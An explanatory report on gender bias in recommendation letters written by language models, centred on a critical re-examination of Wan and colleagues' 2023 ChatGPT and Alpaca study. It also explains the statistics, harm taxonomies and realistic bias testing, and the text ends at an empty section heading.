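# Gender bias in reference letters written by language models, and the limits of testing only two genders

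## Reference letters, language models and the terms used about gender

A reference letter, or letter of recommendation, is an assessment of a candidate by someone who knows them, usually a teacher or an employer, for the people deciding whether to admit or hire them. Since late 2022, letter writers have been able to draft these with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers soon began checking whether the drafts differ for men and women. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, asked ChatGPT for a letter for Kelly, "a 22 year old female student at UCLA", and another for Joseph, a male student with otherwise the same description. The letters described Kelly as "a pleasure to work with" and a "well-liked member" of the academic community, and Joseph as "a natural leader and role model for his peers".

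Neither request included anything about what the student was like. Still, two paragraphs from two letters prove very little. A chatbot usually writes a different letter each time it gets the same request, and the contrast here is in emphasis, since Kelly's letter also praises her academic performance and Joseph's also mentions teamwork. Testing whether the contrast holds across many letters requires statistics, as well as terms for describing the wording and gender.

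### What a letter does in selection

Grades and test scores come in much the same form for everyone, while a letter adds one person's judgement. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) worked with the admissions staff of a US master's programme in public policy to list what matters in the three letters each applicant needs. The list covers how senior the recommender is, how well they know the applicant and how strongly they endorse them, as well as what the letter reports about academic preparation, leadership, commitment to public service and curiosity. It does not include warmth, although a separate cover sheet deals with personality. A draft that dwells on how pleasant an applicant is may therefore leave out something these readers look for.

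The importance of reference letters varies by field. Snedegar, Pilkerton and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation*, cite a 2024 survey in which directors of US residency programmes, where new doctors train, rated the importance of letters in choosing whom to interview at 4.2 out of 5 on average. Letters matter less in undergraduate admissions. *Factors in the admission decision*, from NACAC, the US association for college admission counselling, reports that in autumn 2023, 10.8% of 185 colleges gave teacher recommendations considerable importance, 40.5% gave them moderate importance, and about a fifth gave them none.

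It is less clear whether letters deserve the weight they get. *A Meta‐analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* notes that selectors use letters extensively, though researchers know comparatively little about what they predict. *What aspects of letters of recommendation predict performance in medical school* examined 76 features of 437 letters at one school. Seven were associated with students' standing at graduation, and only three remained so when the features were analyzed together. Phrasing that sways a reader may therefore be a poor guide to the candidate, even when a human wrote the whole letter.

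### How a language model drafts a letter

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This training lets the model write, summarise, translate or rewrite text (*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, 2026). To produce a letter, the model uses the user's request to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the letter is complete.

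In this procedure, the likely continuations are those that resemble the model's training text, including what people have tended to write about women, students and people called Kelly. The model never looks up Kelly. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT Replicates Gender Bias in Recommendation Letters*, much of the past writing in that training text shows men as active workers and women as passive objects.

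After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's answers and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more probable. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, an independent research group, told Scientific American that anyone is unlikely to be able to remove the bias from the training text, and suggested countering it at this later stage. Both stages affect the letters a model writes, and companies often revise the second, so a finding about one version of a chatbot may not hold for the next.

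A reference letter runs to about a page, but the request for Kelly's letter supplied only four facts: a name, an age, a gender and a university. The model had to fill the rest of the page. It mentioned group projects for Kelly and engineering-related clubs for Joseph, though neither was in the request. Researchers use the term "hallucinated content" for statements in a generated letter that the supplied information does not support. When a request contains so few facts, gender is a large part of the information the model has about the candidate.

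Commercial tools can run into the same problem. In Naviance, a platform US high schools use to handle college applications, a teacher selects "Compose", the software drafts a letter from its stored student data, and the teacher edits it before submission, according to PowerSchool's *Naviance AI Powered Letter of Recommendation*. Sandra McCue, an English teacher who tried it, complained in a high-school newspaper article, The Tower Pulse's *an easy way out*, that its questions covered tone but hardly anything about the student, and that "it made up all these details". This was only one teacher's experience, and a fuller student profile might have produced a better letter. Snedegar and colleagues gave ChatGPT more material, telling it to write as a physician and entering the qualifications each applicant had stressed in a personal statement. That much material leaves fewer gaps for a model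 to fill with invented details, though the wording still comes from the model.

### How many letters models help to write

The most direct figure on teachers' use of AI for recommendation letters comes from US high schools. Klein (2024), in *Teachers Use This High Tech Hack to Knock Out Recommendation Letters*, reported a survey by the education research organisation foundry10 in which about a third of teachers had used AI for the letters (130 had and 267 had not). Half of the users wanted to make the job less stressful. A letter can take an hour or more, and a West Virginia counsellor quoted in EdSurge's *Are High School Counselors Encouraging AI for College Applications?* (2025) writes 120 to 150 a year, using AI when short of time or stuck for words. AI drafting has since been added to software that schools already have. PowerSchool added AI-drafted letters to Naviance for the 2025–26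 school year and says the platform is in 35% of US high schools, though that figure doesn't measure how many teachers use the feature.

In medicine, *Trends in Artificial Intelligence Usage in Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Applications* (Hawthorne, Tamburini and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of running actual letters for interviewed applicants at one programme through a commercial AI detector. The researchers counted any letter that scored below "100% human", which gave 13 of 231 letters (5.6%) in the 2022–23 cycle, 9 of 179 (5.0%) in 2023–24 and 44 of 250 (17.6%) in 2024–25. An earlier test found that the same detector recognised 95% of human-written documents, which implies a false alarm rate of about 5%. False alarms alone could therefore account for the first two years, but they are less likely to explain the increase in the third.

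Evidence on related kinds of writing suggests that these numbers are now too low, though none of it is a count of reference letters. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that almost 90% of biomedical papers had such signs by the end of 2025, and the people who write those papers also write references. At the master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied, 56% of applicants in the 2025 cycle sent at least one essay that a detector classed as mainly AI-written, against the programme's rules. Angehr, Bloem and colleagues (2026), in *College Faculty Perceptions of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, found that 77% of the US college faculty they surveyed in summer 2025 had used AI in their work, but the questionnaire did not list reference letters among the purposes.

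### Words for the wording

Researchers who compare letters sort their language into a few kinds. The first four examples below come from letters that ChatGPT wrote for Wan and colleagues. The last comes from *Decoding the Reference Letter* by Mieso, Barnett and colleagues (2024), who designed a workshop on gender bias for medical faculty.

| Kind of language | How it presents the candidate | Example |
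|---|---|---|
| Agentic | as leading, deciding, achieving or standing out | "a natural leader" |
| Communal | as warm, helpful, cooperative or caring | "a joy to work with" |
| Ability | as successful through talent | "natural talent" |
| Grindstone | as successful through hard work | "unwavering dedication" |
| Doubt-raising | with a reservation, often in passing | "while not the best person I've worked with" |

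The most important terms in this report are "agentic" and "communal", which come from social role theory. The theory holds that the roles men and women have historically filled lead people to expect agentic traits, such as assertiveness and independence, from men and communal traits, such as helpfulness and care, from women. Mieso and colleagues review studies of human-written letters in which men were more often described in agentic terms and women in communal ones. In some of these studies, the wording was also associated with who got an interview. They add that both kinds of trait are valuable in a doctor, although medicine tends to reward agentic ones. Communal language is still praise, and a letter full of it can be sincere and accurate. The problem arises when the choice between agentic and communal language depends on the candidate's gender rather than their conduct.

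The categories are not sharply defined. The talent and the dedication in the table come from a single sentence about one man, so a letter can easily score on both sides. Some researchers count "standout" adjectives such as *exceptional* separately, while others treat them as agentic. Doubt-raising language is similar to minimal assurance, as in "he/she can do the job", which expresses no doubt, though the reader may notice how little it claims. Two studies can therefore use the same terms but count somewhat different things.

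### Words for gender, and why a name is only a cue

Gender here means being a man, a woman or something else, both socially and in a person's own understanding. Sex refers to the body. Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender. A trans person's gender identity differs from the sex recorded at their birth. For example, a trans woman is a woman whose birth certificate originally listed her as male. "Non-binary" covers many identities that are not exclusively man or woman, and some non-binary people also call themselves trans.

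English marks gender mainly through third-person pronouns. Most men use *he* and most women use *she*. Many non-binary people use *they*, some use *he* or *she*, and some use neopronouns such as *xe/xem* or *ze/zir* in place of these, as in "Xe led the project, and the whole team trusted xem." Misgendering someone means referring to them with pronouns or other gendered words that do not match their gender, such as calling a trans man "she" or a non-binary performer an "actress".

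A language model has access to all this only through text. It gets a name, a pronoun and perhaps the word "female", each of which can mislead as evidence of gender. Kelly can be a man's name or a woman's. A trans person may or may not have changed names. *They* may refer to a non-binary candidate, or to one whose gender the writer does not know or prefers not to state. Names also suggest age, class and ethnicity, so swapping one for another can change more than the gender. An experiment that changes "Joseph" to "Kelly" in a prompt measures the model's response to that cue. In the example at the start, the name changed together with the word "male" or "female", so we cannot tell from the two letters which of them mattered.

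### Three statistics

Suppose a researcher has 50 letters for women and 50 for men, and has worked out the percentage of agentic sentences in each letter. The two averages will differ a little even if the model treats both groups alike, because letters vary. A t-test compares the gap between the averages with the gap that such variation would be expected to produce:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

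Here m is a group's average, s is its standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical letter lies from the average) and n is the number of letters in it. The further t is from zero, the harder it is to explain the gap between the averages by chance.

The p-value, calculated from t, is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference between the groups. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the finding is wrong, and a very small p-value does not mean that the difference is large.

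An effect size measures how large a difference is. The usual one is Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages in standard deviations: d = (m₁ − m₂)/s. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With two groups of n letters each and the same spread in both, t equals d × √(n/2), so a study that generates thousands of letters can find a statistically significant difference even when d is very small. For example, a d of 0.1 is too small for someone reading a few letters to notice. With 50 letters in each group, it gives a t of 0.5 and a p of about 0.6, which is not significant. With 3,000 in each group, the same d gives a t of 3.9 and a p of about 0.0001.

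A result unrelated to gender illustrates these statistics. Snedegar and colleagues asked medical faculty to rate letters without knowing that a model had written some of them. The ChatGPT letters averaged 4.14 out of 5 and the human ones 3.29, with p below 0.0001. If the ratings had a standard deviation of one point, this 0.85-point gap would give a d of 0.85, a large effect. But only eight people rated the letters, and they all judged letters for the same seven candidates. The t-test assumes independent ratings, which these were not, so the p-value probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

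P-values also need care when a study runs many tests. At a threshold of 0.05, about one test in twenty will come out significant even when there is no real difference. The medical-school study tested 76 letter features, so chance alone would produce about four significant results, and the study found seven. The same problem arises in any study that compares letters on a long list of adjectives, one at a time.

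## What makes a generated letter biased

A t-test can establish that a model's letters for women and for men differ. People who call that difference "bias" usually mean something more, and they do not all mean the same thing. For reference letters, the word covers at least four claims:

1. Difference: the letters change when only the candidate's gender changes.
2. Stereotype: the change follows a common belief about men and women, such as that men lead and women help.
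3. Unsupported content: the letters differ in statements that the supplied facts do not back up.
4. Disadvantage: the change leaves someone worse off.

Wan and colleagues drew on all four in one paper. They defined bias in language style as a statistically significant difference between letters for men and letters for women. They took the traits to look for from research on agentic and communal stereotypes, and they called gendered patterns in hallucinated content "hallucination bias". The disadvantage they warned of in the abstract was "sabotaging application success rates for female applicants", though they did not measure success rates.

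A model can treat the genders differently without following a stereotype. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?* (Belem, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 models of that period on pairs of sentences that differed only in the pronoun and had no words that training text links strongly with either gender. A model counted as neutral on a pair if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. The models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of pairs. For example, 22 of the 28 preferred "We appreciate that he's here" to the same sentence with "she", a preference that is hard to explain by a stereotype.

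A stereotyped difference can also consist entirely of true statements. For example, a biography might mention that the candidate ran a laboratory and mentored younger students. If the woman's letter dwells on the mentoring and the man's on the laboratory, both letters are accurate, but the contrast is still stereotyped. The facts cannot justify it, because both candidates in a counterfactual pair have the same biography. Checking a letter against a CV will therefore catch stereotyped details that the model invents, but not a stereotyped selection of true ones.

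Unsupported content may do no harm. A model might invent a choir for a woman and a chess club for a man, and a reader might ignore both. Whether a difference loses anyone a place depends on how people choose. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) found this with a related task in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* Ten models scored résumés for four jobs, and the researchers simulated selecting the top scorers from pools of eight candidates. They then compared white men with each other group. The gap in average scores had almost no correlation with the gap in who got selected (0.13 for all candidates and −0.02 for qualified ones). A measure of how often a candidate from one group outranked a candidate from the other correlated much more strongly (0.86 and 0.88). An average can miss differences among the top-ranked candidates, who get the jobs. When the models graded essays,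 however, the average gap tracked selection fairly well (0.89 and 0.70). The study used scores rather than letters, but Wan and colleagues also compared averages.

One of the four claims can also be true when an earlier one is false. A model that wrote shorter letters for women could put them at a disadvantage even if the letters contained no stereotypes or invented details.

### Representational and allocational harm

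The usual terms for two kinds of harm that a system can cause, allocational and representational, come from 2017 work by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues. An allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a job or a mortgage. A representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes a group, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. In a keynote that year, reported in Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, Crawford said that representational harm can happen "regardless of whether resources are being withheld".

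A representational harm can lead to an allocational one. Crawford's example was a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searching for a black-sounding name brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. The association with crime is the representational harm. If an employer searches for an applicant's name, sees the advertisement and rejects the applicant, the rejection is the allocational harm.

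Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, give more exact definitions that separate a system's output from its effect on the world. On their account, a stereotyping statement, which can be flattering, treats the members of a group as alike and as different from other people, and treats the shared trait as a mark of really belonging to the group. A demeaning statement lowers a group by setting it apart, without making the trait a test of membership. An erasing statement presents people as more alike than they are, or presents fewer groups than there are, for example by denying that bisexuality exists. In a reference letter, misgendering a non-binary candidate could count as erasure. The definition of erasure is still unsettled, and *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) points out that Corvi and colleagues define an act of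 erasing rather than erasure itself.

These definitions fit single statements better than letters. The sentence "Kelly is a pleasure to work with" is not a claim about women, so any stereotype would be in the pattern across many letters. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers individual outputs and would need to be adapted for distributions of outputs.

Researchers have often been vague about which harm they mean. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave an allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce one. Another 23 gave a vague motivation or none. About one paper in six named both an immediate harm, such as stereotyping, and a more distant one, usually a hypothetical effect on résumé screening. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers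 to specify which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They also argue that representational harms matter in their own right, because language helps to keep some groups below others.

A claim that a model's letters are biased should say how the letters differ and what harm results, specifically enough that someone could test it. "The model's letters are biased against women" is too vague. A testable version is "Given the same biography, the model writes fewer agentic sentences for women, and selectors for research posts rank them lower as a result." Wan and colleagues partly meet this standard. They name the harm and cite studies linking wording to selection, but those studies concern human-written letters.

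### Hard cases

Readers do not always want agentic language. In *What's in a Name?*, Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for, among other letters, one supporting a nominee for a "kind colleague award". Words such as "compassionate" belong in that letter whoever the nominee is, so a count of communal words means little without comparing men and women nominated for the same award. If the women's letters are more communal, the stereotype is present, but it probably hurts men's chances of winning.

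A candidate whose biography is about teamwork should get a letter about teamwork. A woman's letter is biased if a man with the same biography would get a different one. Comparing letters in real use can give a different result from this test. Suppose the women applying to a programme write more about teamwork than the men do. A model that followed each biography faithfully would produce more communal letters for the women, so comparing the programme's letters would show a gender gap, although counterfactual pairs would show none. The gap might still be unfair, but removing it during drafting would mean overriding what the candidates chose to stress.

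Two letters can also be equally strong in different words. Using one biography from Wan and colleagues' data, ChatGPT wrote that the woman "takes pride in her work" and that the man was "a true original, unafraid to speak his mind". Counting words cannot establish which letter is stronger, so researchers have to show the letters to people who select candidates, and the answer may vary with the job. If selectors chose both candidates equally often, there would be no allocational harm, but people who take representational harm seriously would still object because the contrast repeats a stereotype.

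A model that writes the same bland letter for everyone, changing only the name and pronouns, would pass any test for gender differences. It would still serve candidates badly, especially those with an unusual record that a good letter would have explained. A test for gender differences therefore also needs a measure of letter quality.

Finally, the difference may favour women. On some of Kaplan and colleagues' requests, letters for women's names used more agentic language than letters for men's. If selectors reward such language, it disadvantages men, which is also allocational harm. But whether a difference favours someone depends on how readers act on it, and pleasant wording is not always an advantage. Kaplan and colleagues connect some of the language in women's letters with benevolent sexism, the view that men should cherish and protect women, which can sound admiring while implying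 that women are unsuited to lead.

Someone might defend the more agentic letters as a way to make up for biased letters written by people. That would be a reason to treat men and women differently on purpose, and it needs an argument about what fairness requires.

### When equal treatment is the wrong standard

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that research on language models relies too heavily on the assumption that a fair model treats all groups identically. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that 32 were built on this assumption. But the right answer sometimes depends on the group. The draft in the United States applies to men but not women, and a synagogue hiring a director to plan its policies may restrict its search to Jews. Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognise such cases "difference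 awareness".

They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half the correct answer is that the groups should be treated alike. Two scores summarise the results:

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

On questions where the groups do differ, A counts the times the model picks the correct group, B the wrong group, and C "no difference". D and E count the times it picks one group or the other when neither is correct. Missing real differences lowers a model's DiffAware score, and seeing differences that do not matter lowers its CtxtAware score. Random guessing gives one third on both.

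Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, two models from 2024, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on these. Adding a sentence that told the model to avoid bias lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but after the sentence was added, it answered that neither gender was.

Newer models show a similar tendency. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on the four question sets about values rather than facts. They argue that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment as a shortcut. Making a model decide whether the difference between the groups mattered before answering produced the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But giving a model the correct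 answer to that first step did not always improve its final answer.

Wang and colleagues say that their multiple-choice scores may not predict how a model writes recommendation letters. For most jobs a candidate's gender has no bearing on merit, so equal treatment is the right standard. But a letter for a scholarship that only women can hold may need to mention gender, and a letter for the founder of a women's engineering society would be odd if it left out the word "women". Pronouns should differ too. A sensible test therefore looks for differences that the letter's purpose does not call for, so somebody has to state that purpose first. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about tests that only record associations, such as which jobs a model gives to "the woman" and "the man". They regard these tests as useful for finding places to investigate but too vague to show whether a difference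 is wrong, and a simple count of communal words has the same weakness.

### Artificial tests and real tasks

Many bias tests use tasks that no user would want a model to do. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, call these "trick tests" and contrast them with RUTEd (Realistic Use and Tangible Effects) evaluations. In one trick test, the model must work out whom "he" refers to in a sentence about a physician and a secretary. Another measures whether a male or female word is more likely to follow "accountant is". For the RUTEd evaluations, they had models write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary software users, and exercises for people learning English.

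They calculated the same three measures for both kinds of test. The stereotype measure shows how closely the genders in the text match those usual for each job. The other two use the gap between the probability of a man and that of a woman for each job. Skew is the average of those gaps, and neutrality is the average of their sizes, ignoring direction. A model that made every engineer a man and every nurse a woman would therefore have a skew of zero across those two jobs, but the worst possible neutrality score.

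Lum and colleagues found that the middle of three sizes of Meta's Llama-2 model was the least biased on every trick test. On realistic tasks, it was the least biased in two of nine comparisons (three measures on each of three tasks), when about three would be expected by chance. The realistic tasks also gave conflicting results, so a model that does well on bedtime stories may still write skewed letters. The study covered only seven models, all now old, and one kind of bias. Still, it gives a good reason to test for bias in letters by generating letters, and it names the study by Wan and colleagues as one of the closest to its ideal.

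Artificial tests are still useful because they are easy to run and can isolate a cause, as Belem and colleagues did by removing gender-linked words. A test is also not realistic just because it asks for a letter. A request with four facts resembles what a hurried teacher might type, but not what a careful one would.

### From "the letters differ" to "do not use them unchecked"

Wan and colleagues conclude that people should use AI writing help "judiciously". Spelled out, the argument for checking a model's letters before using them has five premises:

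1. When only the candidate's gender changes, the model's letters change.
2. Neither the supplied facts nor the letter's purpose justifies the change.
3. The change survives the writer's editing and reaches the people who select candidates.
4. It harms someone, by costing them a place or by reinforcing a stereotype.
5. Checking would prevent enough of this harm to be worth the effort.

To support the first premise, researchers have to test many counterfactual pairs, using realistic requests and the model that people now use. For the second, they have to compare each letter with the biography behind it and judge what is relevant, which no statistic can determine. For the third, they would have to compare drafts with the letters that teachers and employers actually send, because the amount of gendered wording left in may depend on how carefully the sender edits.

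Showing allocational harm requires experiments in which selectors read letters that differ only in the wording at issue. A claim of representational harm needs either evidence that the letters affect what people believe about men and women, or a moral argument that repeating a stereotype is wrong in itself. An experiment that found no effect on selection would therefore not refute someone who objects to the stereotype.

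Kaplan and colleagues note that letters written by people also contain gendered language, and that AI could in principle help reduce it. This is a reason not to ban the models, since letters written by people may be no better, but it is not a reason to skip checking them. Invented statements are a problem whatever the candidate's gender, and a teacher who knows the candidate can find them by reading a single draft. But the teacher cannot tell from that draft whether the model gives women fewer agentic sentences on average. Finding that out takes hundreds of letters, so that work falls to the companies that supply the models, the institutions that adopt them, or outside researchers.

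## The 2023 study of letters by ChatGPT and Alpaca

Wan and colleagues used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-Turbo) and Alpaca, a smaller model from Stanford University, to write more than 10,000 letters, enough to measure an average difference that nobody could see in a single letter. Their paper appeared in December 2023 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Both models are long out of date, so the results describe the models of 2023. The team also tried Vicuna and StableLM but dropped them because only 8% and 25% of their outputs, respectively, passed a basic check that the text was non-empty, had no long unbroken strings, and contained the word "recommend". Alpaca passed 70% of the time, and ChatGPT always produced a reasonable letter.

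### Letters from a bare description

The first experiment used context-less generation. Each prompt gave ChatGPT a name and gender (Kelly, female, or Joseph, male), one of five ages from 20 to 60, and one of twelve occupations, such as student, chef or podcaster. ChatGPT wrote one letter for each combination, 60 for Kelly and 60 for Joseph.

To compare the wording, Wan and colleagues used an odds ratio. The odds of a word are the number of times it appears divided by the number of times all other words of its type appear. The odds ratio divides the odds in the men's letters by the odds in the women's:

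OR = [m / (M − m)] / [w / (W − w)]

Here m and w are the word's counts in the men's and women's letters, and M and W are the corresponding totals for all words of its type, such as adjectives. If a word makes up 30 of 1,000 adjectives in the men's letters and 20 of 1,000 in the women's, the odds ratio is (30/970)/(20/980), or about 1.5. The word is more typical of the men's letters if the ratio is above 1 and of the women's if it is below 1.

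Most single words are too rare in 120 letters for this to work, so the researchers pooled words into nine lists.

| List | Odds ratio | Words on the list include |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 1.25 | *logic*, *stubborn*, *superior* |
| Agentic | 1.18 | *daring*, *outspoken*, *intellect* |
| Ability | 1.08 | *talent*, *skill*, *clever* |
| Leadership | 1.07 | *lead*, *manage* |
| Standout | 1.06 | *exceptional*, *best* |
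| Professional | 1.00 | *career*, *office* |
| Communal | 0.91 | *help*, *caring*, *warm* |
| Feminine | 0.85 | *gentle*, *loyal*, *polite* |
| Personal | 0.84 | *home*, *family*, *wedding* |

Eight of the nine ratios are in the direction the stereotypes predict, and professional words show no difference. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the word lists overlap. Nine of the ten entries on the agentic list are also on the masculine list, so the high ratios for men on these two lists are partly the same result counted twice. Seven of the twelve communal entries are also on the feminine list.

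The paper also gives no p-values for the ratios, although it calls the associations "significant". Suppose the women's letters contained 100 agentic words and the men's 118 in the same amount of text, a ratio of about 1.18. Even if the model treated both candidates alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The true counts could easily be this low. The paper prints one of these letters in full, for Joseph as a 60-year-old writer, and its only match with the agentic list is in the phrase "I can confidently say", which describes the recommender rather than Joseph.

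The experiment also used only one name for each gender, so it cannot separate the effect of gender from anything else that "Kelly" and "Joseph" suggest. Wan and colleagues present this part as a preliminary exploration, and it supports little more than preliminary conclusions.

The letters in an ordinary pair from the experiment differ much less than the two UCLA letters at the start of this report, which came from a different prompt. Teddy has posted a sample of the released files online as *"Kelly is a warm person" paper data*. In its table of context-less letters, *clg_letters_eval*, the letter for Kelly, a 30-year-old entrepreneur, opens by crediting her with "exceptional business acumen, dedication, and a passion for innovation". The matching letter for Joseph opens with his work ethic, commitment to excellence and innovative solutions to complex problems. These openings give little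 indication of which candidate the model was supposed to be favouring.

### Letters from a biography

The second and main experiment used context-based generation. The biographies came from a dataset of Wikipedia articles that records only men and women. Wan and colleagues took paragraphs about each person's career and personal life, replaced the name with a random one, and switched the pronouns where necessary. This gave 3,014 biographies of men and 3,014 of women, in counterfactual pairs. The prompt told the model it was a "prestigious" member of the candidate's profession and asked it for a recommendation letter. ChatGPT wrote 6,028 letters, one for each biography, and 4,228 of Alpaca's passed the check.

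The pairs match less well than this description suggests. One row of the released table *all_2_para_w_chatgpt_eval* contains a biography of the actress Lauren Bacall, rewritten to be about a man called Heath Steppe. The software changed "she" to "he" but left much of the rest unchanged, so Steppe "was crowned miss greenwich village" and was nominated for best supporting actress. It also changed the pronouns of other people in the story, so the wife of the director Howard Hawks "urged his husband" to give Steppe a screen test.

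A model given this text gets contradictory information about the candidate's gender. It may also recognise the real person. Another row of *all_2_para_w_chatgpt_eval* attributes Isabelle Adjani's biography to a woman called Alfre Franchi but keeps the film titles, co-stars and awards. Contradictory information about gender would tend to make men's and women's letters more alike, so the measured gap could be too small.

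Another flaw could bias the result in either direction. Steppe's biography is entirely in lower case and has errors such as "gave his an honorary academy award", while Franchi's, which needed no change of gender, has normal capitals and grammar. If the same happened throughout, every pair contains one clean biography and one damaged one. The effect would cancel out if half of the original subjects were women and half were men. If most were women, the men's letters would more often be based on damaged text, which could explain some of the difference between the letters.

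The choice of people also matters. Comedians, actors, dancers, models, podcasters and musicians make up 72% of the biographies, and writers another 19%. The rest are chefs, athletes and artists. There are no students, doctors or academics, for whom reference letters matter most. A performer's biography often includes remarks on looks and charm (Bacall's biography quotes a magazine on her "cat-like grace"), but a teacher who enters a student's grades and activities gives the language model no such material.

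### How the letters were scored

For each letter, Wan and colleagues calculated the percentage of sentences that were formal, positive and agentic. They used formality to measure how professional the candidate appears, and positivity to measure how excellent the candidate appears. They scored both with existing classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, but had to build their own for agency. They asked ChatGPT to rewrite short biographies in agentic and communal versions, then used about 600 of the results to train and test a small language model that tells the two apart.

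The classifiers marked 100% of the sentences in Steppe's letter as positive, 91% as formal and 64% as agentic, or 11, 10 and 7 sentences out of 11. The letter has only ten ordinary sentences, so the classifiers must also have labelled the sign-off, "Sincerely, [Your Name]", as the eleventh. Because the letter is so short, one more or one fewer agentic sentence would change its agency score by nine percentage points. Franchi's letter scored 100%, 87% and 40%, but she and Steppe have different biographies, so the difference between their scores is not evidence of bias.

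Wan and colleagues then used t-tests to compare the average scores of the men's and women's letters. The t values were positive on all three measures for both models, meaning that the men's letters scored higher.

| Model | Measure | t | p | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Agency | 10.47 | 1 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT | Positivity | 5.93 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT | Formality | 1.48 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
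| Alpaca | Agency | 8.42 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.26 |
| Alpaca | Positivity | 1.47 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Alpaca | Formality | 3.04 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

The paper describes all six differences as significant, but it counts any p-value below 0.1 as significant. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the differences in ChatGPT's formality and Alpaca's positivity are not significant. The p-values are also consistent with one-sided tests, which test only for a gap in the expected direction. A two-sided test, which allows for a gap in either direction, would double a p-value of 0.07 to about 0.14. There is no such doubt about the agency results, because chance would almost never produce a t-value of 8 or 10, and the results for the two models agree.

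### How large the difference was

The paper reports no effect sizes, but rearranging the earlier formula that links t and d gives an estimate, where N is the total number of letters in both groups:

d ≈ 2t / √N

For ChatGPT's agency scores this is 2 × 10.47 / √6,028, or about 0.27. The last column of the table uses the same calculation.

The formula assumes independent groups of equal size. ChatGPT's groups are equal in size but not independent, because it wrote a letter for a man and a letter for a woman from each biography. A paired test, which compares the two letters from each biography, would have suited the design better and would probably have given even smaller p-values, with the same average gap. The paper does not report how many of Alpaca's usable letters were for women, so the calculation also assumes that about half were.

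By the usual rule of thumb, a d of 0.27 is small. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped and a man's letter is paired at random with a woman's, the man's letter will be more agentic in about 58 of 100 pairs. Without bias, the figure would be 50. About 61% of the women's letters would score below the men's average for agency. The man's letter would be more positive in about 54 of 100 pairs and more formal in about 51.

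Some of the language around the study is stronger than these numbers support. The paper calls its findings "a haunting reality", and Scientific American wrote that the output of such tools "discriminates against women". In 2023 these models did tend to write about men in more agentic terms, but most of the variation between letters had nothing to do with gender. A small tendency can still matter if thousands of people use the same model and selectors respond to the wording.

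### Whether the agency score can be trusted

The strongest result depends on an agency classifier that the researchers built themselves. It was right about 90% of the time on test examples from the same source as its training data. Two of the researchers later tested it on a new set of agentic and communal sentences, and it was right only 66.49% of the time (Wan and Chang, 2024, *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*). Always answering "agentic" would have scored 53%. The lower accuracy may be partly because the classifier was trained on whole biographies but tested on single sentences.

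If a classifier makes mistakes at random, it will understate the difference between men's and women's letters. Suppose that 60% of the sentences in men's letters and 50% in women's are really agentic, and that the classifier mislabels a third of each kind at random. It will then report about 53% and 50%, shrinking a gap of ten points to about three. Mistakes that depend on gender, however, can exaggerate the difference, for example if the classifier tends to label any sentence about an actress or a mother as communal.

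Wan and Chang later built a more accurate classifier and used it to score the biography-based letters again. It marked 57.47% of sentences as agentic in the men's letters and 55.15% in the women's. The men's letters still scored higher, which makes it less likely that the original result came from quirks of the first classifier. The check is not fully independent, since ChatGPT wrote the training sentences for both classifiers.

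The gap in the new scores is 2.3 percentage points. For letters as long as the two described above, which have 11 and 15 sentences including sign-offs, that amounts to one extra agentic sentence in every three or four letters. Wan and Chang give no standard deviation for these scores. If each letter has 13 sentences and the scores vary about as much as they would by chance, the gap corresponds to a d of about 0.17, somewhat smaller than the original estimate.

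Neither classifier measures how strong a sentence is. "He has starred in several films" and "he is the finest actor of his generation" could both count as agentic, though the second helps the candidate far more. A percentage also doesn't show where a sentence appears, and a hurried reader may remember only the opening and the last line.

### Word lists and extracts

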